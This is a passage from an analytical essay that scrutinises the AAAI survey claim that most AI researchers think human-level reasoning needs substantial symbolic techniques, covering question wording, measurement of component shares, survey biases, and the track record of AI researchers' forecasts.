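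Forecasters give a very different impression. Matthew Barnett posted the question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events and have their forecasts scored. In about October 2024, the median forecast from 267 forecasters was 95%, and the mean was 84.8%.

The gap between the two shows that a minority was much less sure. If every forecaster counts equally, the more confident half gave at least 95%, so the other half must have averaged between 70% and 75%. Even the less confident half, on average, thought deep learning was the likely basis. These forecasters are self-selected members of the public, and the prospect of a good score is a weak incentive when the answer may be years away. But they had to give a probability for a definite claim, which respondents to a tick-box survey don't have to do.

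The 95% forecast does not necessarily contradict the AAAI's 61.8%. AlphaProof is based on deep learning but also depends on a symbolic proof checker at every step. Most people would describe an AGI with a similar design as "based on deep learning", but some respondents could still consider it half symbolic. The forecast counts against a purely symbolic route and against a hybrid in which the network is a minor part. It leaves open whether the AGI will call a code interpreter or contain a logic engine.

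Barnett's question is also about what will happen first, while the AAAI's is about what is needed. If two routes to AGI were possible and companies had put nearly all their money into one, a forecaster should expect that one to succeed first, however good the other was.

### Which answers can be compared

Only the AAAI survey asked for a minimum share of techniques. All except the smallest polls report percentages, but the percentages measure different things. The Metasurvey's predictions are estimates of how many colleagues agree, Metaculus collects probabilities, and Müller and Bostrom's figures are proportions of respondents who ticked a box. In their survey, 21.3% ticked a logic-based approach, which is not an estimate of symbolic AI's share of techniques. None of these figures can be averaged with the AAAI's.

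The Metasurvey's statement about expert biases is the closest match to the AAAI's question, because both are about necessity. At least 61.8% of the AAAI's respondents thought that some symbolic AI would be required, while 51% of the Metasurvey's thought that expert-designed biases would be necessary for some problem. The AAAI's figure could be higher because its members have a longer attachment to logic and planning, or because "symbolic AI techniques" can include tools that no expert built into the model. The surveys differ in too many ways for the 11-point gap to show that opinion changed.

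Comparing results within one survey is safer than comparing them across surveys. Neural networks were more popular than logic among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling. Only the preference for combining approaches recurs across very different surveys. A majority chose it in 2009, integrated architectures tied for second place on Müller and Bostrom's list, and most of the AAAI's respondents rated the integration of learning and reasoning as highly important. This preference is better supported than any particular percentage because it appears in answers to differently worded questions.

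| Source and date | Who answered | Question, in short | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Which paradigm will the first AGIs use? | Eight listed paradigms | Majority for a combination |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 32 people at a conference | How brain-like will the first human-level machine be? | Circle one of three | 8 very close, 12 inspired by biology, 12 artificial |
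| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Which approaches might contribute most? | Tick any of 17 | Integrated architectures 42.0%, neural networks 39.6%, logic 21.3% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 NLP authors | Will scaled-up existing techniques be enough for any NLP problem? | Four-point agreement scale | 17% agreed |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Same | Will linguistic structure be necessary for some? | Same | 50% agreed |
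| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Same | Will expert-designed biases be necessary for some? | Same | 51% agreed |
| Barnett, about October 2024 | 267 forecasters | Will the first AGI be based on deep learning? | Probability | Median 95%, mean 84.8% |
| AAAI, published 2025 | About 262 AI researchers and students | What minimum percentage of symbolic techniques does human-level reasoning require? | Percentage, probably in steps of 25 | 61.8% answered 50% or more |

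## How wording and answer options shape the estimate

The AAAI asked respondents to estimate "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". It published that phrase without defining any of its terms, and two researchers who agree on every technical fact could give very different answers.

Suppose Dana and Emil both expect engineers to connect a neural network to a logic solver within five years. They agree that the combined system will solve 80% of the problems on a broad test of reasoning, the same share as people solve. They also agree that the network alone would solve 20%, and that the solver alone would solve none because it can't read the questions. Both think a much larger network could reach 80% by itself after decades of further work.

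Dana and Emil read the question in different but reasonable ways. Dana answers 0%, because a machine without symbolic parts could eventually reach human-level reasoning. Emil is thinking of the machine that engineers will build in five years. Without its solver, that machine would lose 60 of its 80 points, so Emil answers 75%.

### Phrase by phrase

"Minimal percentage" means the smallest share in any machine that would do the job, but the wording doesn't specify which machines to consider. Dana considers every machine that anyone could ever build, while Emil considers only those within reach. A minimal percentage also depends on how much other computation the machine does. If the solver does 2% of the computation, engineers could run the network ten times on each problem, ignore nine of the answers, and bring the solver's share down to about 0.2%. The machine would still need its solver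 just as much, so a component can be indispensable even when its minimal share of the computation is practically zero.

"Required" can mean that nothing else could work, that nothing else is affordable, or that nothing else works as well. "For reaching" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how developers get to human-level reasoning or to what the finished machine contains. AlphaGeometry's network, for example, learned from theorems and proofs that a symbolic engine had generated. Respondents thinking about development should count such a generator even if the finished network could run without it, but those thinking about the finished machine should not.

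What counts as "human-level reasoning" depends on which people are the standard, which tools they may use and which problems they face. Someone thinking of chip design may see much more use for a solver than someone thinking of everyday common sense.

### What researchers count as symbolic

"Symbolic AI techniques" is the hardest phrase to interpret because published definitions differ so much. Sarker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, apply "symbolic" to any approach based on explicit symbol manipulation, including graph algorithms and term rewriting (replacing one expression with another by rule, as in simplifying x + 0 to x). By that definition, a phone's route planner is symbolic AI. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, use a much stricter definition for systems that combine neural and symbolic methods.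 They call an approach neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings are used directly in learning or inference. Much of the conventional code in Claude Code that Marcus counts as symbolic AI would probably not meet that requirement.

People also disagree about whether an LLM that uses external tools counts as neurosymbolic. *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026), a paper about Arabic grammar, describes a classification by Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin that includes two kinds of neurosymbolic design. In "injective" designs, symbolic information enters the network's own processing. In "federative" designs, the network and the symbolic component stay separate and communicate through an interface, as when an LLM calls a solver. A respondent who accepts this classification would therefore count such a system as neurosymbolic.

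In *Characterizing Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in NLP*, Lyubovsky, Madaan and Yang (2022) asked 25 graduate students, professors and research scientists in natural language processing to define "neuro-symbolic reasoning" and to rate their familiarity with the term from 1 (never heard of it) to 10 (coined it). The paper reports that all of them mentioned some combination of neural networks and symbolic representations, but one of the answers in its appendix is "I do not know."

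People who knew the term well defined it more specifically, but their definitions differed. Some emphasised operations on symbols, such as arithmetic, which the network then doesn't have to learn. Others emphasised added knowledge, or rules that constrain what the network can output. Several mentioned the way people think.

The disagreement is clearest among respondents who rated their familiarity at 8, the highest rating in the appendix. One calls any combination of a neural model and a "program" neurosymbolic if it works better than either part. Another thinks logic makes a network neurosymbolic, probably first-order logic, the kind with variables and "for every x". A third gives a very modest example, a language model that tracks several candidate sentences at once and uses symbolic rules to guide which ones it keeps. An LLM with a Python interpreter clearly fits the first definition but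 doesn't obviously fit the second.

The survey had only 25 respondents, too few to show how common each interpretation is, and its questions were about "neuro-symbolic" rather than "symbolic". But the AAAI's respondents had to make the same decision about what to count, and nothing in the published question would have helped them agree.

Lyubovsky and colleagues count any discrete representation as symbolic, including ordinary language, though they note that people usually mean something more structured. They also point out that all neural methods in their field take in and produce discrete symbols, such as characters and words. By that definition, no language model is 0% symbolic, and Dana's answer would be impossible.

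Even people who agree on what counts as symbolic can disagree about how much of a system is symbolic. In one system from the review of 22 research papers, a language model writes a placeholder wherever a city or a date belongs, and a small separate model fills in the right one. If everyone agreed to call the placeholder mechanism symbolic, one person could still say that half of the system's components are symbolic, and another that hardly any of it is.

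### A percentage of what?

Dana and Emil's imaginary machine has the same problem. Suppose the solver accounts for 95% of the code that people wrote by hand, because the network's abilities are in its weights. It still does only 2% of the computation. Here are five ways to state how symbolic the machine is:

| What one measures | Solver's share |
|---|---|
| Number of components | 50% |
| Hand-written code | 95% |
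| Computation | 2% |
| Successes lost without it | 75% |
| Average added contribution (Shapley value) | 37.5% |

Shares measured by the loss of successes can't be parts of a whole, though this seems the most natural measure for a question about what reasoning requires. If the solver's share is 75%, the network's share by the same method is 100%, because the solver alone solves nothing, and the two add up to 175%.

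The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this. It adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

1. If the solver comes first, it solves nothing. Adding the network raises the score to 80, so the solver contributes 0 points and the network 80.
2. If the network comes first, it solves 20% of the problems. Adding the solver raises the score to 80, so the network contributes 20 points and the solver 60.
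3. The solver's average is (0 + 60) / 2 = 30 points, and the network's is (80 + 20) / 2 = 50.

These add up to 80, and the solver's 30 points are 37.5% of that. If the survey's options went up in steps of 25 percentage points, as the published percentages suggest, 37.5% would fall halfway between two options. A respondent who had done this calculation would have had to round down to 25% and join the 38.2%, or round up to 50% and join the 61.8%.

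The Shapley value depends on how one divides the machine into components, so it is no more the true share than the others. Suppose engineers describe the solver as a translator and a logic engine, each useless without the other. The machine is the same, but the 60 points that need every component are now split equally among three components instead of two. The translator and the engine get 20 points each, which raises the symbolic share to 40 of 80 points, or 50%. If the engineers instead describe the network as two parts that need each other, the solver's share falls to 20 of 80, or 25%.

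In a real system, the estimate of a component's contribution also depends on what the rest of the system may do once that component is removed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with school word problems, Codex solved 72.0% with a Python interpreter and 65.6% when it reasoned in English instead, so by that comparison the interpreter accounted for about 9% of the successes. Codex solved 23.2% when it had to work out its programs' results itself, and by that comparison the same interpreter accounted for about 68% of the same model's successes on the same problems.

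Further measurement wouldn't settle which figure is right, because 60 of the imaginary machine's 80 points exist only when the network and the solver work together, and there is no correct way to divide those points between the two. Each row of the table is still a good answer to a narrower question. The share of the code matters to whoever maintains the machine, the share of the computation to whoever pays for it, and the loss of successes to anyone who wants to know what happens if the solver fails. The AAAI's question didn't specify which of these figures respondents should estimate.

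### How answer options move the numbers

When a question is this vague, the answer options can influence what people say. If the AAAI offered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, three of the five options count as "at least 50%". If all 262 people had picked at random, about 60% would have chosen one of those three, which is close to the actual figure of 61.8%.

If the respondents had clicked at random, 40% of them would have answered 75% or more, and 20% would have answered exactly 50%. Only 24.8% answered 75% or more, and about 37% seem to have chosen 50%. The respondents were therefore not clicking at random, and the full set of answers contains real information. But the headline figure alone is close to what an uninformative survey would have produced.

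**Scales as information.** The large group at 50% raises the question of whether people are drawn to the middle of a scale. In the best-known experiments on this, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked people how much television they watched each day. Some people got a low scale, whose top option was anything over two and a half hours. Others got a high scale, whose bottom option was anything below that. Only 16.2% of people given the low scale reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the high scale.

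In *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, Schwarz and Bienias (1987) propose that answer options affect what people report because people treat the scale as information. They assume the researchers know the subject and have put typical behaviour in the middle and unusual behaviour at the ends. Someone who can't remember how much television they watch, but thinks they are average, picks something near the middle.

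If that is right, the answer scale should affect estimates most when people know little about what they are estimating. Schwarz and Bienias tested this with 142 students, who reported weekly viewing for themselves, a close friend or a typical student at their university. The low scale ended at "more than 10 hours", and the high scale began at "up to 10 hours".

| Whose viewing | Over 10 hours, low scale | Over 10 hours, high scale |
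|---|---|---|
| Their own | 12% | 44% |
| A close friend's | 14% | 51% |
| A typical student's | 13% | 71% |

The pattern matches their prediction, but the groups were small and the difference between the rows was not statistically significant. The basic effect, however, was one of ten that held up consistently when *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples.

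Nobody has observed the smallest symbolic share that a human-level reasoner needs, so AI researchers have little to remember or look up, even though they know far more about AI than students know about one another's television habits. A respondent with only a vague opinion might reasonably have taken 50% as the moderate answer, but the same person might have chosen 10% if the options had been 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and "more than 20%".

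**Partition dependence.** Estimates also depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Somebody who knows nothing about next week's weather could give Sunday a 50% chance of being the hottest day, because it either will be or won't, or about 14%, because it is one of seven days. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from an equal split over whatever possibilities the question brings to mind, and then adjust too little for what they know. In their studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that designs procedures for obtaining such estimates.

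In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated some earlier experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. Some participants estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, and others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The median answer was 23.75% for the first wording and 15% for the second. In another test, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median was 70% when the wording suggested two possible outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, and two of the tests, a question about companies and a choice between bets, found no reliable effect.

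The AAAI's question names only symbolic techniques, which suggests two categories, symbolic and everything else, and an equal split of 50% each. A question that also listed neural networks, probabilistic models and evolutionary methods would suggest 25% each. The longer list should hardly change the answers of researchers who have firm views about the symbolic share, but it might change other researchers' answers a lot.

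Even a moderate pull could change which side of the headline a person falls on. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's answer as a weighted average of what the expert really thinks, the equal split, and answers to earlier questions. Take someone who really thinks that the minimum is 30%, and suppose, purely for illustration, that an equal split of 50% has a weight of 40%:

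0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38

If the answer options are in steps of 25 percentage points, a person whose estimate is 30% should choose 25%, but a person whose estimate has drifted to 38% will choose 50%.

Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers here, an effect Prava and colleagues call carryover. The AAAI's respondents ticked the properties a process needs to count as reasoning, and more than three quarters ticked the ability to incorporate knowledge. If they saw that list before the question about the percentage, many may have had databases and rules in mind when they answered it.

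Any of these effects could have shaped the AAAI's result, but its report gives answers to only one version of the question and doesn't describe a test for any of them. The effects may have been small, since expertise seems to reduce at least some of them. And 50% is a sensible answer from someone who wants an equal partnership between learning and symbols.

### How much wording has moved AI researchers' forecasts

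Surveys that compared different versions of a question show that the way it is asked affects AI researchers' answers too. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Many questions had more than one version, and respondents were randomly assigned to one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results.

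One version of the question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. Both versions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, even though the dates should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks or is itself a complex task.

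The format of the answer mattered too. Half the participants gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance at fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves.

| Machines outperform people at | What participants filled in | Years until a 50% chance |
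|---|---|---|
| Every task | Years | 17 |
| Every task | Probabilities | 34 |
| Every task | Both formats combined | 24 |
| Every occupation | Both formats combined | 93 |

The comparison between 17 and 34 years is cleaner, because the event is the same and only the format differs. The gap between tasks and occupations is larger but harder to interpret. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking through a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further away. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind, or that people overlooked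 the instruction to ignore adoption. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap was not peculiar to one sample.

Another question in the survey resembles the AAAI's more closely, because it asked how much a single input contributed. Participants estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one input, such as funding or training data, had been halved. More people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The AAAI's question is at least as abstract, so some of its respondents may have misunderstood it too.

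Wording has changed other estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they had first seen example odds for rare events. However, when AI Impacts added one more example to its definition of AI safety research, opinions about how much priority such research deserves stayed the same. Researchers have good reason to randomise such changes because it is hard to predict which ones will matter.

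### Questions that would be easier to interpret

A better survey would start by defining its terms, above all whether a code interpreter counts as symbolic and which people set the human standard. It could also drop the percentage and describe something that one could observe. For example:

*What is the probability that, by the end of 2030, a model that can write out its reasoning but cannot run code or call any other program will score at least as high as the median of 500 adults? The test has 1,000 new problems in everyday planning, law, medicine and mathematics. The adults have pencil and paper.*

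The same people could then give a probability for a model that is allowed to use such programs. Somebody who answers 30% to the first question and 90% to the second expects external tools to help a lot, while somebody who answers 85% and 90% expects them to help little. Dana answered 0% to the AAAI's question and Emil answered 75%, but they would answer these two questions almost identically because they agree about what each machine could do.

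If the organisers still wanted a share, they would have to say what it is a share of. They could ask what fraction of its successes a system would lose if it had no solver or interpreter but could adapt by other means. Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the question would show how much the format and wording affect the answers. Half could type any number while the other half chose from a list, which could run from 0% to 100% for some and from 0% to "more than 20%" for others. The survey could also ask some people for the maximum percentage that can be learned instead of the minimum that must be symbolic. If symbolic and learned techniques together make up the whole, a minimum of 30% for one implies a maximum of 70% for the other, so the average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. This check wouldn't detect a pull towards 50%, because two answers of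 50% also add up to 100%, so the survey would still need to compare different lists.

A single number also doesn't show how sure people are. Two respondents may both answer 50%, one convinced that half is right and the other with no idea. Asking how likely different values are would distinguish them. It would also let people put some probability on exactly 0%, the value that determines whether symbolic techniques are necessary at all. AI Impacts' method of taking three points from each person and fitting a curve is a practical model, although 196 of its participants gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for the chance that an event has happened by a given year. If the survey instead asked for the probability of each of several ranges, people would tend to spread their answers evenly over them, so the survey would also have to randomize the ranges.

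A survey about the route to human-level reasoning would need a separate question about training, because even if a model is tested without tools, symbolic programs may have generated its training data or checked its answers while it learned. Only the developer knows whether they did, so answering that question would depend on what developers disclose.

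## Who answered, when, and how far they speak for the field

The AAAI survey shows only what its respondents think, and they were hundreds of people who chose to take it. The 61.8% comes from those who also chose to answer the part on reasoning. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the findings to "a panel of hundreds" of AI researchers, which wrongly suggests that someone had selected them for their expertise. The AAAI's president did select the 24 researchers who wrote the report, but not the survey's respondents.

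### From the whole field to 262 people

The AAAI's result is based on about 262 answers, but AI researchers are a very large group. Grace and colleagues report that, for its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at just six leading venues in a single year.

| Stage | People | Who may be over-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Published at six leading venues in 2022 | About 21,800 | Authors of machine learning papers |
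| Reached by the AAAI | Not published | People with ties to the association |
| Answered the survey | 475 | Academics, North Americans |
| Answered the questions on reasoning | About 262 | People who work on reasoning |

The introduction to the AAAI report doesn't give the number of people invited, so nobody outside the association can calculate a response rate. It also doesn't specify whether "the entire AAAI community" meant paying members, conference authors or everyone on a mailing list.

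That matters because these groups probably have different views about symbols. The AAAI dates from 1979, when symbolic methods dominated the field, and its first president was Allen Newell. The panel still included researchers known for symbolic work, such as Eugene Freuder and Alan Mackworth, pioneers of constraint solving, and Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, known for work on planning and logical satisfiability. But it also included specialists in learning, such as Thomas Dietterich and Peter Stone, and most papers at the AAAI's annual conference are now about machine learning, computer vision or language. An invitation to recent conference authors would have reached mostly people who train models, whereas one to long-standing members might have reached many more who build planners and solvers. The report's introduction doesn't break the respondents down by area of AI.

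Academics outnumbered corporate researchers by more than three to one, although the largest models come from corporate research. Only a fifth of the respondents were from Asia. In AI Impacts' survey, 39% of the people who forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task had been undergraduates in Asia, counting only those whose background is known. The two Asian shares aren't directly comparable, because one is based on where people live now and the other on where they studied, but the gap is large. Region can matter, since researchers educated in Asia expected that milestone 11 years earlier than the others did. Nobody has published a similar comparison for opinions about symbolic AI.

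The last step, from 475 people to 262, is the best documented. People seem to have picked topics close to their own work. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 79% called the topic relevant to their research, and 44.7% called it very relevant. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 74% called that topic at least somewhat relevant.

The report's chapter on embodied AI notes that these respondents were self-selected and warns, "that bias must be kept in mind". Brooks's chapter on public perceptions of AI gives the same warning in almost the same words. The reasoning chapter does not. Its summary opens by reporting that the AAAI community "appears to strongly agree on the importance of reasoning", although its figures come only from people who had chosen reasoning as a topic. The warning is slightly less needed there, because more people answered the reasoning questions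 than those on embodied AI or perceptions, but 45% of the sample still skipped them.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

Pollsters usually report a margin of error, which measures how much a result could vary by chance alone. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that gives

1.96 × √(0.618 × 0.382 / 262) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points either way. If the 262 people were a random sample, the share of the whole group answering "at least half" would probably lie between 56% and 68%, which is still a majority.

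But nobody drew them at random, and the margin of error doesn't cover that problem. The 213 people who skipped the questions on reasoning also had opinions, and the result for all 475 depends on what those were:

| Skippers who would have said "at least half" | Result for all 475 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 35% | 50% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 61.8%, the same as those who answered | 61.8% |
| All | 79% |

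The extremes are very unlikely, but they show what the data alone can establish. The majority holds only if more than about 35% of the people who skipped the question would have agreed with it. That seems a fairly safe assumption, since their support for symbols could be about 26 points lower than that of the people who answered.

Survey researchers express the same reasoning as a formula for nonresponse bias:

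bias = share missing × (result among those who answered − result among those who did not)

If 40% of the people who skipped the question would have said "at least half", the bias is 0.448 × (61.8 − 40), or 9.8 points, which brings the 61.8% down to 52%. Missing answers cause no bias if the people who answered and the people who skipped hold the same views, but even a small difference matters when most answers are missing.

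Most answers are missing if the survey is meant to represent the AAAI community rather than just the 475 respondents. Suppose, for illustration, that the invitation reached 5,000 people. Then about 95% of them gave no answer about symbols, and the true share who would say "at least half" could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. The majority would disappear if 49% of those who didn't answer held that view, only 13 points below the share among those who did. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what its respondents think, but much weaker evidence of what the AAAI community thinks.

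### Interest in the topic

A survey's response rate alone is a poor guide to its bias. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies that had some information about nonrespondents. Surveys with low response rates were not reliably more biased than others, and the bias often varied a lot between questions in the same survey. Bias depends on whether people's reasons for not answering are related to the question.

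Interest in the topic is one such reason. Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko tested its effect in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They telephoned groups such as teachers, new parents and older people, and offered them surveys on topics that did or didn't concern their group. The odds of taking part were about 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest them. If 50% of the uninterested people took part, for example, about 58% of the interested people would.

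An effect of that size, applied only once, would not explain the AAAI's majority. Suppose the 475 respondents were evenly divided, and those who favoured a symbolic share of at least half had 40% higher odds of choosing the questions on reasoning. About 59% of them would then have answered, compared with 51% of the others, and the published result would have been 54% in favour.

The same preference may also have operated earlier, when people decided whether to take the survey at all. If an evenly divided community received the invitation, few people replied, and the same 40% applied at both stages, the shares would be:

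- 50% among everyone invited
- 58% among those who took the survey
- 62% among those who answered the questions on reasoning

The match with the published 61.8% is a coincidence, and the calculation rests on the extreme assumption that interest in reasoning perfectly predicts opinion. In fact, many people interested in reasoning train LLMs to reason, and a survey on 17 aspects of AI research would not obviously attract logicians in particular. Still, two moderate, ordinary selection effects could together turn an even split into a clear majority.

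The answers to the other questions suggest that such effects were limited. About a quarter of the respondents ticked a formal system and solver as something reasoning requires, and the share would presumably have been higher if specialists in logic and solvers had dominated this part of the survey. The respondents may have been unusually interested in reasoning but no more committed to symbolic methods than others in the field.

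The AAAI could check part of this with data it already has. It asked all 475 respondents about their field, employer and region, so it could compare the 262 with the 213. If the two groups were similar, the result for the whole sample would be more believable. Comparing respondents with the people who never replied would take more work.

### How AI Impacts chose and checked its sample

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts set out to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found email addresses for 92% of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It received 2,778 responses, 15% of the number of working addresses.

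The response rate was 15%, but the organisers had tried to limit the influence of opinions on who took part. They offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Participants received many of the questions at random, whereas the AAAI's respondents chose their topics. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. This removes nearly all of the self-selection that occurred between the AAAI's 475 and its 262.

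Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. These differences are considerable, but most of the characteristics had no significant relationship with forecasts, so correcting for them would change little.

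The choice of venues made little difference to the forecasts either. Earlier surveys had covered only NeurIPS and ICML, both strongly associated with machine learning. Authors from those two conferences and authors from the four new venues differed by about three months on when machines would outperform people at every task. They differed by six years on when machines would do so in every occupation, a small gap for an event that respondents expected in about 93 years.

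The comparison doesn't establish that the AAAI's community thinks much like the rest of the field, even though the AAAI's own conference is among the four new venues. It pools that conference's authors with those from ICLR, which is devoted to learned representations, so a difference between the two groups could have cancelled out. None of the questions compared were about symbolic methods, where one would most expect the AAAI's community to be distinctive. Checks based on employer or citations can't detect a difference in opinion between two people with similar employers and citation records.

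### Before and after the first reasoning models

The AAAI report's introduction doesn't date the survey. The panel began work in summer 2024, and Rossi announced the finished report at a conference that ran from 27 February to 4 March 2025, according to the AAAI calendar, so the survey must have taken place between those dates. It probably didn't start right away, because the panel first had to settle on the topics.

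AI changed quickly during those months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reach a silver-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 and announces o3 |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open reasoning model |

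People who responded in early September could judge LLMs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the most impressive mathematical reasoner at the time was a hybrid with a proof checker. By late January, respondents could also have watched R1 work through a problem in plain text. All of them answered before July 2025, when an LLM reached a gold-medal score without a proof checker, and before the long proofs of autumn 2026.

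Opinions in the field can shift a lot in that time. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and by October 2023, about fourteen months after the 2022 survey, the date had moved to 2047.

It is harder to guess whether the estimated symbolic share would have risen or fallen since early 2025. People might lower their estimates because LLMs have written proofs in English, or raise them because the Riemann proof relied on Lean. Either way, the 61.8% is an opinion about systems that researchers now consider old.

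### How well AI researchers have predicted AI

Mathematics is a good test because symbols clearly matter in mathematical reasoning. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could solve one without further human input. In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 27 years, the longest time for any of the 39 tasks in the survey. The forecast for proving new theorems worthy of top journals reached 50% after 22 years.

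OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. A strict judge might not count it, because people helped to coordinate the agents. One early success also doesn't refute a forecast of a 50% chance by 2050, which leaves some chance of an earlier date. But the error looks large, and averaging about 250 estimates per task did not remove it, since averaging cancels errors in different directions but can't correct a mistake that most people share. The AAAI's question about symbols had only slightly more answers.

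Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, pioneers of symbolic AI, made the opposite mistake in 1958, when they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts'.

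In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, about many developments, including whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%. Knowledge of the subject helped, but even the specialists thought the event very unlikely.

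*Expertise in a method.* None of these studies compared the accuracy of researchers who work on different methods, so there is no direct evidence on whether specialists in logic or in neural networks better predict how much AI will need each method. The closest large study is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which scored tens of thousands of predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. Experts were hardly better than well-informed outsiders at predicting events in their own specialty. Those who interpreted everything through one big idea did worst, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject.

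AI researchers may be different from political experts because they can test their ideas more easily. But they too have reasons to misjudge their own methods. People often choose a method because they believe in it, then spend years among others who made the same choice. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent his career on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. Simon and Newell had been similarly optimistic about symbolic search. Both sides have made such mistakes, but these are famous examples, so they can't show how common the mistakes are.

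Grace and colleagues note that people who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI were more worried about it than others. These people may have been worried because they understood the subject better, or may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Similarly, if researchers who know the most about symbolic methods gave the highest percentages, the reason could be what they know or why they entered the field.

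In AI Impacts' survey, neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when people expected machines to outperform humans at every task, though each comparison involved only a little over 200 people. Grace and colleagues still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. That is a good reason to ask them which obstacles they see and what would overcome them, but a weaker reason to trust their numerical estimates, particularly those that can never be checked. The Olympiad forecasts could be checked against a result on a known date, but no future event could show that the right answer to the AAAI's question was 50% and not 25%.
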